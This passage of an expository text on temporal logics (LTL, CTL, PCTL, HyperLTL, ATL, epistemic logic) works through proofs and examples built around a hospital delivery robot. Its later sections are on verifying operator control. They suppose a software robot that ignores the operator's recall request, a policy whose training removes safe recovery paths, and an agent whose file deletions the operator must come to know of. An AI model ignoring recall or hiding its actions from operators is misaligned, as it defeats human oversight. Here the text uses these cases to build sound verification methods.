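2. The first system satisfies AG EF dock, because the robot can step from the corridor to the dock. All its traces therefore satisfy φ.
3. The only trace of the second system, an endless stay in the corridor, is also a trace of the first. The second system therefore satisfies φ too.
4. But the robot in the second system cannot reach the dock, so it violates AG EF dock, which contradicts the assumption.

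The proof uses only one property of LTL, that its formulas are conditions on traces, so a more expressive linear-time logic would fail in the same way.

In the other direction, the LTL formula FG p has no equivalent in CTL. Gordon uses a system with three states to show that the obvious candidate, AF AG p, has a different meaning. Let p be ¬ward, so that FG p requires the robot to stay out of the ward from some point on. The robot starts outside, in state s₀, and can wait there for any length of time, possibly forever. It may enter the ward, s₁, once, after which it moves to a storeroom, s₂, and stays there. Every run either remains in s₀ forever or passes through s₁ once and ends in s₂, so every run satisfies FG ¬ward.

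AG ¬ward, however, is false in s₀, because the robot can still enter the ward from there. The run that stays in s₀ forever never reaches a state where AG ¬ward is true, so the system violates AF AG ¬ward. The CTL formula requires every run to reach a point after which the robot cannot enter the ward, whereas the LTL formula requires only a point after which it does not.

The other plausible candidate, AF EG p, is too weak. If the robot can either stay outside the ward forever or keep entering and leaving it, then EG ¬ward is true at the start, although some runs visit the ward infinitely often.

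To rule out every CTL formula, not just these two candidates, Emerson and Halpern built an infinite series of pairs of systems. In the first system of pair i, some path infinitely often visits states where p is true. In the second, every path visits such states at most i times. They showed by induction on formula length that no CTL formula of length i or less distinguishes the two starting states. EGF p distinguishes them in every pair, so no CTL formula is equivalent to it. The negation of EGF p is AFG ¬p, so CTL cannot express the LTL formula FG ¬p either.

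Shaulian reports that Orna Kupferman, Shmuel Safra and Vardi showed in 1996 that every LTL property that CTL can express has a deterministic Büchi automaton, which places it in the recurrence class of the hierarchy. CTL therefore cannot express FG p or strong fairness, which lie outside that class. CTL cannot express every LTL property in the class either. F(p ∧ X p), "p eventually holds at two consecutive positions", is a guarantee property and so belongs to the recurrence class, but Emerson and Halpern proved that CTL cannot express it.

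Checking whether a CTL formula has an LTL equivalent is easier than checking whether an LTL formula has a CTL equivalent. Kfoury (2018) explains in *Model-Checking* that if one deletes all the path quantifiers from a CTL formula, either the resulting LTL formula is equivalent to the original or no LTL formula is. Shaulian wrote in 2017 that nobody knew whether any algorithm could decide if an LTL formula has a CTL equivalent.

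A few requirements need CTL* because they combine linear-time and branching-time properties. Gordon's example is the disjunction of FG p and AG EF p, which neither LTL nor CTL can express.

### Keeping recovery possible

Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives "it is possible to recover from any fault" as an example of a property that is not linear. AG EF dock has this form. It rules out any reachable state from which the robot cannot get back to the dock. A robot that can lock itself in a storeroom, or drain its battery far from the dock, violates the formula even if neither has happened in a thousand trials. The formula does not make the robot return on any schedule, so it allows long delivery rounds.

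AG EF dock does not guarantee that the robot will ever return. The first of the two systems above satisfies it, although one of that system's runs never leaves the corridor. GF dock is stronger. It excludes that run, and it implies AG EF dock because every reachable state lies on some run, and that run must visit the dock again.

If the robot chose its steps at random, with fixed probabilities above zero, this difference would almost vanish. In a finite model that satisfies AG EF dock, the robot can reach the dock from any reachable state within some fixed number of steps k. Let δ be the smallest probability, over these states, that it does so. The probability that it misses the dock for jk steps is at most (1 − δ)ʲ, which shrinks to zero as j grows, so the robot returns with probability 1. This argument fails if the robot follows a policy that always picks the same action in the same state,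 and the robot may then never return even though it can from every state.

Training can also make AG EF dock false. Suppose engineers verify a model of everything the robot's motors allow, and training then settles the robot on one policy, which removes some of the runs. Every LTL formula that held before training still holds, since, as Kfoury notes, if every trace of one system is also a trace of another, the first satisfies every LTL formula that the second satisfies. But AG EF dock can fail, as it did when the step to the dock was removed from the corridor example. A check on the full model therefore establishes that the building and the hardware contain no traps, but engineers have to check the model again with the policy in place to establish that the trained robot can still return.

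The path back may also depend on someone else, such as a nurse who opens a door. E does not distinguish the robot's choices from the nurse's, so stating that an operator can force a recovery requires a logic that separates the participants' choices.

### The cost of checking

A CTL model checker works outward from the innermost parts of a formula, marking the states where each part is true. For EF dock, it marks the states where dock is true, then keeps marking states that have a step to a marked state until it finds no more.

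Suppose the robot can move back and forth between its dock and a corridor, and between the corridor and a ward. From the corridor it can also fall down a flight of stairs, where it stays. The algorithm marks the dock, then the corridor, then the ward, and stops, leaving the stairs unmarked. AG EF dock is equivalent to ¬EF ¬EF dock, so a second pass looks for states that can reach an unmarked one. It marks the stairs, then the corridor, and then the dock and the ward. Since every state can lead to the stairs, AG EF dock is false everywhere. If the engineers block the stairs with a gate, the second pass marks only the stairs, and the formula becomes true in the other three states.

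Each pass needs to follow each transition at most once. If the model has size m (states plus transitions) and the formula has length n, checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to m × n. For LTL, Orna Lichtenstein and Pnueli found an algorithm in 1985 that takes time m × 2^O(n), where O(n) means at most a constant times n. For a formula of length 20, the factor is 20 for CTL and could be about a million for LTL if the constant is 1.

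This comparison exaggerates the practical advantage of CTL. The exponential factor is a worst case, and LTL model checkers tend to do well on formulas that have CTL equivalents. The equivalent CTL formula can also be exponentially longer, and then the shorter checking time per symbol does not help.

Branching also adds little to the computation that model checking needs. CTL* takes about as much as LTL, because the model checker can start with the innermost quantified formula, use the LTL method to find the states where it holds, replace it with a new atomic proposition that is true in exactly those states, and continue outwards. LTL model checking takes a lot of computation because LTL formulas can nest temporal operators without quantifiers between them.

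### How the industry chose

CTL was more widely used at first. In *Branching vs. Linear Time* (2001), Vardi called it the dominant temporal specification language in industry, partly for historical reasons and partly because verification took less computation. He also reported the common belief that specification is easier in LTL and verification is easier in CTL. But he argued that CTL was unintuitive, made it hard to verify a system one component at a time, and was incompatible with methods that combine formal search with simulation.

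Two pairs of formulas illustrate the complaint about intuition. In LTL, X F p and F X p both mean that p will be true at some later position. In CTL, AX AF p and AF AX p have different meanings. Suppose a robot's next step takes it either to its dock or further along the corridor, and in the second case it docks one step later. Either way, it then leaves for good. AX AF dock is true at the start, but AF AX dock is false, because on the run where the robot docks at once, it is never certain to dock at the next step.

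A simulator produces one run at a time. That run can violate an LTL safety formula and so reveal a bug, but it cannot refute EF dock, because the robot might have reached the dock by a path that the simulator did not take.

Hardware companies settled the debate when they agreed on a common property language. In Vardi's account, the standards process started in 2000 with four candidates: IBM's Sugar, Intel's ForSpec, Motorola's CBV and Verisity's E. Sugar had begun as a more convenient notation for CTL, and the process involved a "fierce debate" over linear and branching time. The result, the Property Specification Language (PSL), is LTL with regular expressions, clocks and resets, plus an optional branching-time extension that Vardi describes as an acknowledgement to Sugar. According to *A Practical Introduction to PSL*, the IEEE standardized the language in October 2005. PSL strongly influenced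 SystemVerilog Assertions, another industrial standard.

Vardi had advised Intel on the design of ForSpec, so he recounts this history from the winning side. His account ends with an email that Clarke sent on July 23, 2009: "I no longer want to be considered a proponent of Branching Time Logic." Clarke had received the 2007 Turing Award, with Emerson and Joseph Sifakis, for developing model checking. The quoted sentence does not include his reasons, and it does not affect the theorems. The standards were also written for circuits, where engineers mostly need properties that hold on every run.

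### Without path quantifiers

With LTL alone, engineers can still answer simple questions about possibility indirectly. To find out whether the robot can reach its dock, they use a model checker to verify G ¬dock. If the check fails, the counterexample is a run that reaches the dock. This method does not extend to AG EF dock, which requires such a run from every reachable state.

LTL also cannot require that a system be able to behave in more than one way. Emerson and Halpern's example is a process that serves a keyboard. It should be able to wait forever, in case nobody types, and also to receive a character and process it. The nearest LTL formula, "the process waits forever or eventually handles a character", allows a program in which a character always arrives and endless waiting is impossible. In CTL, one can add the missing conditions with EG wait ∧ EF handle.

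Two systems with the same traces can differ in what they allow people to do. Suppose two robots repeatedly leave their docks, go down a corridor, visit the east or the west wing, and return. One robot chooses a wing as it leaves its dock, and the other chooses at the end of the corridor, so staff can redirect it until then. The traces are the same, so every LTL formula has the same truth value for both robots. The CTL formula AG(corridor → (EX east ∧ EX west)) is true only of the second. A model checker that accepts CTL, such as NuSMV, can verify the formula for the second robot from a model of it, but no monitor can establish it from traces alone.

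## Regular patterns that LTL cannot express, 1980 to 2005

LTL cannot express AG EF dock because that requirement is not a condition on single traces. It also cannot express some requirements that are conditions on single traces, including a few simple enough for a three-state automaton to check. Logicians determined which requirements LTL can express by comparing it with first-order logic, an older notation with explicit variables.

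### LTL and first-order logic

In first-order logic over sequences, variables stand for positions in a trace. The formula x < y means that x comes before y, and call(x) means that call is true at position x. The quantifiers ∀ and ∃ mean "for every position" and "for some position". G(call → F deliver) becomes

∀x(call(x) → ∃y(x ≤ y ∧ deliver(y))).

First-order logic over sequences resembles the notation with clock variables that Pnueli abandoned in 1977 as too powerful. Kamp had already proved in his 1968 dissertation that temporal operators can match this logic. *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014) proves a version in which every first-order formula about one position has an equivalent temporal formula built with "until" and "since". In 1980, Dov Gabbay, Pnueli, Saharon Shelah and Jonathan Stavi showed that "since" is unnecessary for formulas evaluated at position 0. LTL therefore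 expresses exactly the same properties of traces as first-order logic over sequences.

One consequence is that past operators add no expressive power at position 0, although they can make formulas exponentially shorter. Another is that any rule that refers only to the order of positions and the propositions true at them has an LTL formula, however many time variables it uses. This includes the rule for which Pnueli counted four.

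The LTL equivalent of a first-order formula may be enormous, however. Translating LTL into first-order logic lengthens a formula by at most a constant factor, but Rabinovich notes that the growth in the other direction is *non-elementary*, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. Deciding whether a first-order formula is satisfiable also takes non-elementary time, whereas polynomial memory is enough for LTL. Albert Meyer remarked in 1980 that the equivalence made LTL "theoretically uninteresting". Vardi considers this too pessimistic, because logics with the same expressive power can require such different amounts of computation.

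A regular expression describes a set of sequences using concatenation (one pattern followed by another), choice, and the star, which repeats a pattern any number of times. *Star-free* expressions omit the star but allow complement, "every sequence that does not match this pattern". They can still describe long sequences. For example, G ¬ward is the complement of "anything, then ward, then anything", and "anything" is the complement of the empty set. In 1979, Wolfgang Thomas proved that the star-free expressions for infinite sequences have exactly the power of first-order logic, and so of LTL. LTL therefore cannot express properties that need a star.

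### Every second step

The standard example comes from Wolper's *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983). A proposition p must be true at every even position and may be true or false at odd positions. For instance, a robot might have to check its battery at every second step and be free to check it at other times.

The obvious formula, p ∧ G(p → XX p), is too strong to express that p is true at every even position. It requires p to be true at the start and, whenever p is true, to be true again two steps later. This guarantees p at all even positions but also excludes traces that should be allowed. Schwarzentruber's *Temporal logics LTL, CTL and CTL∗* gives the trace in which p is false only at position 3. There p is true at every even position, but the formula is false because p is true at position 1 and false two steps later. If p means that the robot checks its battery, the formula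 requires a robot that makes one voluntary check at an odd step to check at every odd step from then on.

Wolper discusses another candidate, p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p), which makes p strictly alternate. It fails on the trace where p is always true. LTL can express strict alternation because the current value of p determines whether the position is even or odd. Without strict alternation, the trace may not contain this information.

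To show that no other formula works, Wolper considered the traces τᵢ in which p is false only at position i and no other proposition is ever true. Removing the first position of τᵢ leaves τᵢ₋₁. By induction on the structure of the formula, Wolper proved that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all the traces τᵢ with i > n.

- **Atomic propositions.** If i > 0, then p is true at position 0 of τᵢ, whatever i is.
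- **¬ and ∧.** If the parts have the same truth value on all these traces, so does the whole.
- **X φ.** Its truth value on τᵢ is that of φ on τᵢ₋₁. Since φ has only n − 1 occurrences of X and i − 1 > n − 1, that value does not depend on i.
- **φ U ψ.** Both φ and ψ have constant truth values on τᵢ, τᵢ₋₁, …, τₙ₊₁. If ψ is true there, φ U ψ is true at once, and if both are false, it is false at once. If only φ is true, the truth value of φ U ψ on τᵢ is its truth value on τₙ, which is the same for every i.

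The battery rule is true of τᵢ if i is odd and false if i is even. A formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on τₙ₊₁ and τₙ₊₂, so it cannot express the rule. The same argument applies to "every third step" and any other interval longer than one step. Each X can look one step further ahead, but U cannot distinguish an odd number of similar positions from an even number.

Path quantifiers do not help express these patterns. In a system with only one run, A and E mean the same thing, so a CTL* formula has the same truth value as the LTL formula left after deleting its quantifiers. Wolper's argument therefore applies to CTL* as well.

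Yet the rule is a safety property, and an automaton can check it with only the states *even*, *odd* and *violated*. *Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties* (Wilke, 1999) describes the feature of this automaton that LTL cannot express. A *counter* is a string that, when read repeatedly, takes the automaton through a cycle of two or more different states. Here the string p is a counter because it leads from *even* to *odd* and back. A regular set of finite strings is expressible in temporal logic exactly when its smallest deterministic automaton has no counter, and a similar result holds for infinite traces. This gives a mechanical test for whether LTL can express a regular requirement.

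### Grammars, fixpoints and regular expressions

After 1980, some logicians called LTL "expressively complete" because it matched first-order logic in expressive power. Wolper thought the term was a poor choice for computer science because the properties LTL cannot express are so ordinary. Vardi and Wolper later observed in *Reasoning about Infinite Computations* that completeness has no obvious meaning for sequences. Propositional logic is complete because it can describe any set of truth assignments, but sets of traces have no comparable natural standard.

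Vardi argues for Büchi automata as the standard because a specification language should be as expressive as the model of the systems it describes. Once a model includes fairness conditions, it is essentially a Büchi automaton. The sets of traces these automata accept are called *ω-regular*, and researchers found several ways to extend LTL to express them all. The table shows how four extensions express "p at every even position".

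| Extension | Formula | Deciding satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified propositions | ∃q(q ∧ G(q ↔ X ¬q) ∧ G(q → p)) | non-elementary |
| Grammar or automaton operators | 𝒢(p, true), where 𝒢 stands for the pattern "first, second, first, second, …" | polynomial memory |
| Fixpoints | νP.(p ∧ XX P) | polynomial memory |
| Regular expressions | ((true, true)*, true) triggers p | polynomial memory |

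The first formula introduces an auxiliary proposition q that strictly alternates, and requires p wherever q is true. An engineer whose tool accepts only LTL can do the same by hand by adding a variable *tick* to the model, making it flip at every step, and writing G(tick → p). Lamport used this method to turn safety properties into invariances, as with the variable *permitted*.

Wolper's solution was to define a new operator for each grammar of a simple kind. The grammar for 𝒢 has two rules, which alternate forever between the operator's two arguments. In 1983, Wolper, Vardi and Sistla replaced the grammars with finite automata, with one operator for each. In the third row, νP stands for the largest set P of positions such that, for every position in P, p is true there and the position two steps later is also in P. Fixpoint formulas are compact but hard to read when nested; Vardi calls his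 version of GF p "not too readable".

The last row uses an operator from Intel's specification language. The formula "e triggers φ" is true at a position if φ is true at the end of every stretch that starts there and matches the regular expression e. The expression in the table matches every stretch of odd length, and one that starts at position 0 ends at an even position.

### Engineers choose regular expressions

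Intel began using model checking in the 1990s. According to Vardi, its users found CTL too weak, so the company developed its own linear-time language, FSL. In 1997, Intel started work on a successor and asked Vardi to help. He suggested LTL, but the Intel team replied that it could not express many properties that engineers were already writing in FSL. He then proposed the automaton operators and the fixpoints, which would have solved the problem without making satisfiability or model checking harder in theory. The team rejected both because validation engineers typically had only a basic knowledge of automata and logic.

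The next year, Avner Landver of Intel asked about regular expressions, which he knew from IBM's language Sugar. Vardi answered that they were equivalent to automata. This exchange led to ForSpec, which Intel released in 2000. Its core is LTL with "triggers", and it also supports hardware clocks and reset signals. In 2003 the standards committee chose Sugar as the base of PSL, which Vardi attributes to business considerations, but adopted ForSpec's main features. PSL therefore included regular expressions, which Vardi reports are highly popular with verification engineers.

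Their popularity is weak evidence that engineers often need to count modulo some number. Vardi illustrates the operator with a rule that LTL can also express: if a message goes out and is not cancelled at the next step, then *sent* is true at that step. In LTL, this is G((send ∧ X ¬cancel) → X sent). Regular expressions describe events in the order they happen, which is an advantage even where LTL is expressive enough.

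Vardi considers PSL and its relatives too untidy for theoretical study. In a 2012 talk, he proposed *linear dynamic logic* (LDL) as the new standard. LDL combines regular expressions with two operators. The formula [e]φ means that φ holds after every stretch of steps that matches e, and ⟨e⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one. G q becomes [true*]q, and the battery rule becomes [(true, true)*]p, meaning that p holds after any even number of steps. Expressions can also run backwards, so LDL doesn't need separate past operators.

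In his slides, Vardi sums up the case for LDL in the slogan "LTL is Dead, Long Live LDL!". LDL keeps LTL's linear time, simple syntax and exponential translation into automata, and it can express all the ω-regular properties. The first half of the slogan is premature, since Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues still described LTL as the de facto standard logic for system specifications in 2023. LDL has been adopted more widely on finite traces, using a version that De Giacomo and Vardi defined in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

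### Counting without a bound

Suppose the delivery robot also lends out infusion pumps, and the number of returns must never exceed the number of loans. This is also a safety property, but no finite automaton can check it.

Suppose a deterministic automaton with k states could check that returns never outnumber loans. It has only k states, so two of the k + 1 loan counts from 0 to k, say i and j with i < j, must leave it in the same state. If exactly j returns follow and then nothing else happens, the trace with j loans obeys the rule but the trace with i loans breaks it. The automaton accepts both traces or rejects both, so it is wrong about one of them. The same argument works for a nondeterministic automaton if we track the set of states it could be in.

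None of the extensions in the table can express this rule, because they can express only properties that finite automata can check. Stronger logics exist, but they have drawbacks. For example, adding concatenation to the fixpoint logic lets it express some non-regular requirements but makes satisfiability undecidable.

A limit on the number of pumps brings the rule back within LTL. With one pump, loans and returns must alternate:

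(¬return W loan) ∧ G(loan → X(¬loan W return)) ∧ G(return → X(¬return W loan)).

With two pumps, the latest event no longer determines how many are out, since a loan may leave one or two out. A formula has to refer to the last time the same event happened twice in a row. Two loans in a row mean both pumps are out, and two returns in a row mean neither is. The first event must therefore be a loan, and these pairs must alternate, starting with two loans.

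With ten pumps, an automaton needs twelve states, one for each number from 0 to 10 and one for a violation. It has no counter in Wilke's sense, because each repetition of a string changes the number of pumps by the same amount, so the number never cycles. An LTL formula therefore exists for every limit. Wilke's general construction gives a formula whose size is at most doubly exponential in the number of states. A carefully written formula may be much shorter, but even the one for ten pumps would be tedious to write and read.

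Counting is easier outside the formula. A monitor can track loans and returns with an integer and set a proposition *overdrawn* when returns exceed loans, which reduces the requirement to G ¬overdrawn. A model checker can do the same if the hospital owns a fixed number of pumps. Without that limit, the model would have infinitely many states.

### Shifts, procedures and subtasks

LTL's inability to count modulo n often matters little for robots and software agents, because the trace already contains the relevant information. If two robots take alternate shifts, for example, LTL can require the shifts to alternate by using a proposition for each shift. The limitation Wolper identified applies only if the shift has to be worked out from the number of steps.

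The same is true of repeated procedures. If cleaning a room consists of washing, rinsing and drying, LTL can require the robot to repeat the three steps in order and never stop partway through a round, because the last step determines the next one. If the procedure consists of two identical scans, so that the total number of scans must be even when the robot leaves, LTL cannot express the requirement. Giving the two scans different names in the log solves the problem, and so does a regular expression. (Limits on rates over a sliding window also involve counting, but they call for logics with quantities.)

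Nested subtasks are harder. An agent that splits a task into subtasks, and splits those again, must finish each subtask before the one that contains it. If the depth of nesting is unlimited, this is at least as hard as the pump rule, and a checker needs a stack, which is memory that can grow with the nesting. If the depth is limited, a finite automaton is enough, but it must track which subtasks are open. For five kinds of subtask and a maximum depth of three, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 possible sequences of open subtasks. A program can easily handle that many, and it can generate the automaton from the depth limit and the list of subtasks, so nobody has to write the corresponding formula.

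## Requirements about sets of runs, 1994 to 2014

Counters and stacks make a checker more powerful, but it still checks one trace at a time, and a system passes if each of its traces does. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) writes this as T ⊆ P, meaning that every trace in the system's set T belongs to the property P. Some ordinary requirements do not have this form. For example, a hospital may want falls to be rare, callers to get equal treatment, an operator to be able to recall the robot, and the robot not to enter a ward on a guess. Neither LTL nor CTL* can express any of these, although CTL* also describes how a system branches.

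### How likely a failure is

Suppose the robot's rounds take it past an open staircase. On each round, it either gets past the stairs and starts the next round or falls down them and stays there. Two states, *round* and *stairs*, are enough to model this. From *round*, one step leads back to *round* and another to *stairs*, where the proposition *fall* is true. A careful robot falls with probability 0.001 on each round, and a careless one with probability 0.5.

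The two models have the same states, steps and labels, and therefore the same traces, so every LTL formula has the same truth value for both robots. CTL* cannot distinguish them either, because A and E depend only on which paths exist, and these are also the same. For example, both robots violate G ¬fall and satisfy EF fall.

In 1994, Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson added probabilities to computation tree logic, creating probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its models are Markov chains, in which every step has a fixed probability. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and these products determine the probabilities of sets of infinite runs. PCTL replaces A and E with an operator that compares the probability of a path formula with a number. For example, P(X fall) ≤ 0.01 is true of the careful robot at the start of a round and false of the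 careless one.

The formula P(F fall) ≤ 0.01, however, is false of both robots, because a robot that takes the same small risk on every round, forever, eventually falls with probability 1. PCTL therefore also has a version of "until" with a limit on the number of steps, which can be used to define F≤100, "within 100 steps". The careful robot falls within 100 rounds with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095, so it satisfies P(F≤100 fall) ≤ 0.1. The careless robot almost certainly falls within the first ten rounds. For a system that never halts, a limit on the probability of failure usually needs a time limit too.

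Probability operators can also be nested. The formula P(G P(F≤20 dock) ≥ 0.99) = 1 is similar to AG EF dock but stricter. It requires that from every state the robot can reach, it gets to its dock within twenty steps with probability at least 0.99.

Checking a given Markov chain takes polynomial time. To find P(F dock), the model checker solves a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state, which is the probability of reaching the dock from that state. Each state's probability is the average of the probabilities at the next states, weighted by how likely each step is.

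It is much harder to find out whether any system at all satisfies a PCTL formula. This question was open for 30 years until Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic are Highly Undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can answer it, even for formulas that use only F and G. They encode the value of a counter as a pair of probabilities, which lets a formula describe the whole computation of a machine with two counters. Their result implies that no proof system can prove all the valid PCTL formulas and only those. An engineer can check a robot against a list of PCTL requirements but has no general method for finding out whether the list contradicts itself. If the formulas compare probabilities only with 0 and 1, the question is decidable in exponential time.

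Requirements on learned systems often have this probabilistic form. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define the *safe success rate* of a software agent built on a language model. It is the share of tasks in a set that the agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies a given temporal formula. A requirement such as "at least 95%" applies to all the runs together, although the formula applies to each run separately.

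Tests can support a requirement of this kind, although they can never establish G ¬fall. If a robot's probability of falling were 0.001 or higher per round, it would complete 3,000 independent rounds without a fall less than 5% of the time. So 3,000 rounds without a fall are fairly good evidence that the probability is below 0.001, as long as the policy and the building stay the same.

### Comparing two runs

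Suppose a learned model decides how soon the robot answers each call, and the hospital requires it to treat callers the same if they differ only in name. This means that if two runs have the same calls at the same positions, they must also have deliveries at the same positions, whoever the callers are. A short argument about unions of sets of runs shows that LTL cannot express this requirement.

1. Suppose that some LTL formula φ expresses the requirement.
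2. A fast robot answers every call after one step, and a slow robot answers every call after ten. Each treats Ana and Ben alike, so all the traces of both robots satisfy φ.
3. A moody robot behaves like the fast robot on some days and like the slow one on others. Its set of traces is the union of theirs, so all its traces satisfy φ too.
4. But the moody robot may answer Ana after one step and Ben after ten. It violates the requirement, which contradicts the assumption.

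The argument uses only the fact that a system satisfies a formula when each of its traces does. It therefore also applies to automata, regular expressions and every other linear-time extension of LTL.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues explain in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) why a CTL* formula can't compare two runs by starting with two path quantifiers, as in AAφ. The second A starts a new path and discards the old one, so φ is only about the new path.

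A counting argument shows that no CTL* formula can express this requirement. Consider systems in which either Ana or Ben calls at the first step, Ana gets her delivery n steps later, Ben gets his m steps later, and nothing else happens. Such a system meets the requirement exactly when n = m. The truth of a CTL* formula at the start depends only on which of its subformulas are true on Ana's branch and which are true on Ben's. There are finitely many subformulas but infinitely many possible delays, so two different delays, say 40 and 70, must make the same subformulas true on Ben's branch. The formula then has the same truth value in a system where both callers wait 40 steps, which meets the requirement, and in one where Ana waits 40 and Ben waits 70, which does not. If no delay could exceed ten steps, a CTL* formula could list the cases for these small systems. LTL still could not express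 the requirement, since the union argument needs only two delays.

Clarkson and Schneider called a requirement on a whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*. Formally, it is the set of all trace sets that an acceptable system may have. Their main examples come from computer security. Under one policy, nothing users with a high security clearance do may affect what users with a low clearance observe. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

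Much of the theory of safety and liveness carries over to hyperproperties. A single bad prefix shows that a safety property is violated, while a safety hyperproperty may need a finite set of finite prefixes. For example, two prefixes with the same calls refute equal treatment if Ana has her delivery in one and Ben is still waiting in the other. A monitor that watches one run cannot find such a pair, but a tester can produce one by repeating a call under another name.

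Clarkson and colleagues built a logic for hyperproperties, HyperLTL, by giving names to traces. A formula begins with quantifiers such as ∀π ("for every trace π") and ∃π ("for some trace π"), and deliver_π means that deliver is true in trace π. All the named traces advance together, one position at a time. Equal treatment becomes

∀π ∀π′ ((deliver_π ↔ deliver_π′) W ¬(call_π ↔ call_π′)).

In any two runs, the deliveries match at least until the calls first differ. The formula does not mention names, so it also covers runs with different names.

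To check a formula with only ∀ quantifiers, one can run copies of the system side by side as a single larger system. Checking equal treatment takes two copies, so a model with 1,000 states becomes one with a million. Formulas that mix ∀ and ∃ take more computation to check, and in the worst case each switch between the two adds another exponential to the computation required. Clarkson and colleagues' 2014 prototype took about ten seconds or less on systems with up to ten states, but it could not handle systems with 1,000.

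The existential quantifier also matters for training, which removes some of a system's runs. A system that satisfies an LTL formula, or a HyperLTL formula with only ∀ quantifiers, still satisfies it after runs are removed. This is not true of every requirement. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system's possible outputs must not depend on a secret bit. The system arbitrarily chooses to output 0, 1 or the secret bit, so it meets the requirement, because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If one removes runs until the system always outputs the secret bit, it no longer does. A model that passes a confidentiality check before training may therefore fail it once training has narrowed its behavior.

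Requiring identical deliveries is too strict for a model that samples its answers at random, because even the same caller may get different service on different days. A fairer requirement is that Ana and Ben have equal, or nearly equal, probabilities of prompt service. Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour proposed HyperPCTL, a logic for such comparisons, in 2018.

### What an operator can force

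AG EF dock requires a path back to the dock from every reachable state, but following that path may depend on the robot's cooperation. Suppose an operator has a recall button, and the robot waits in the corridor when nobody presses the button. In a hardwired design, the button controls the motors directly, so a press always sends the robot to its dock. In a software design, a press is only a request, and the robot may ignore it.

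The two designs have the same states, steps and labels. From the corridor, the robot can stay or move to the dock, and it never leaves the dock. No LTL or CTL* formula can therefore distinguish the designs, and AG EF dock is true of both. But only the hardwired design lets the operator bring the robot to its dock whatever the robot does.

The models do not specify who chooses each step. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) adds this information by treating a system as a game in which every player chooses a move at each step, and the combination of moves determines the next state. The paper's logic, ATL, has a quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ for every group of players A. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F dock is true if the players in A have a strategy that leads to the dock whatever the other players do. The quantifiers of CTL are special cases, with E ("on some path") corresponding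 to the group of all players and A ("on all paths") to the empty group.

The recall requirement becomes AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F dock. Alur and colleagues call this "adversarial possibility", in contrast to the "collaborative possibility" of CTL. They cite an earlier verification of a multiprocessor's memory protocol, in which engineers used the CTL formula AG(EF read ∧ EF write) to show that no processor could be permanently shut out of a memory cell. That formula is true even if a processor gets access only when all the others cooperate, whereas the ATL version requires that the processor can get access without their cooperation.

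An ATL model checker works like one for CTL. To check ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F dock, it marks the dock, then marks every state in which the operator has a move that leads to a marked state whatever the robot does. In the hardwired design, pressing the button is such a move in the corridor, so the algorithm marks the corridor. In the software design, pressing the button leads to the dock only if the robot complies, so the corridor stays unmarked and the formula is false there.

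As with CTL, checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. Checking ATL*, which extends ATL in the way that CTL* extends CTL, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. An ATL* formula can state that a player has a strategy that enforces an arbitrary LTL formula, and checking this is essentially reactive synthesis.

These complexity results assume that every player always knows the exact state of the game. If players have only partial information, like an operator who watches the robot through a few cameras, Alur and colleagues show that checking ATL formulas is undecidable in general.

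For a robot with a learned policy, the natural requirement is that the operator can recall it whatever the policy does. An engineer can verify this without analyzing the neural network, because the formula covers every move the robot could make. Training cannot make the requirement false, because it only removes some of those moves. However, the proof does not cover moves that the model omits, such as the robot wedging itself in a doorway or damaging the recall button's receiver.

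### What the robot knows

Suppose staff sometimes unlock the ward door, which counts as giving permission, and the robot cannot observe whether they have. A robot that pushes against the door on every round gets in only when it has permission, so it satisfies G(ward → O permit). The designers may still object that the robot is guessing, because they want it to enter only if it knows it has permission.

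Logicians express this with an operator K, for "the robot knows that". K φ is true at position i of a trace if φ is true at position i of every trace of the system that has looked the same to the robot up to then. The requirement is

G((¬ward ∧ X ward) → K O permit),

meaning that whenever the robot is about to enter, its observations so far already guarantee that permission has come. Ronald Fagin, Halpern, Yoram Moses and Vardi gave the standard account of such logics in their textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*. LTL with this operator is called epistemic temporal logic.

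The union argument shows that LTL cannot express the requirement. In one system, staff always unlock the door at position 1, and the robot pushes it and enters at position 2. The requirement holds because every run contains the permission, so the robot knows about it at position 1. In a second system, staff never unlock the door, and the requirement holds because the robot pushes but never enters. In a system with both runs, the robot cannot tell them apart at position 1, so in the run where it enters, it does so without knowing that it has permission. The combined system therefore violates the requirement, although each of its runs comes from a system that meets it.

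CTL* fails for the same reason as in the example of Ana and Ben. Suppose the robot can hear a bell. In one run, it has permission, the bell rings after n steps, and the robot then enters. In the other, it has no permission, the bell rings after m steps, and the robot stays outside. If n and m are equal, the robot does not know that it has permission when it is about to enter. A formula would therefore have to compare n with m, but no CTL* formula can compare arbitrarily long delays on different branches.

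K is redundant when the robot's observations alone determine whether it enters, with no lock or coin toss involved. If such a robot enters in one run, it enters in every run that has looked the same to it. If the rule that permission must come before entry holds in all runs, then permission has been given in all of these, which is what K requires. Verifying the rule without K is therefore enough for this robot. Checking the log of a single run is not enough, because a lucky guess and a justified entry can leave the same log.

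K is harder to avoid when the knowledge in question is someone else's. For a learned software agent, one might require that whenever it has deleted a file, its operator eventually knows this:

G(delete → F K_operator O delete).

An LTL formula can require a particular alarm to sound after each deletion. This does not ensure that the operator knows when a deletion has occurred, because the alarm may also sound when the agent has deleted nothing.

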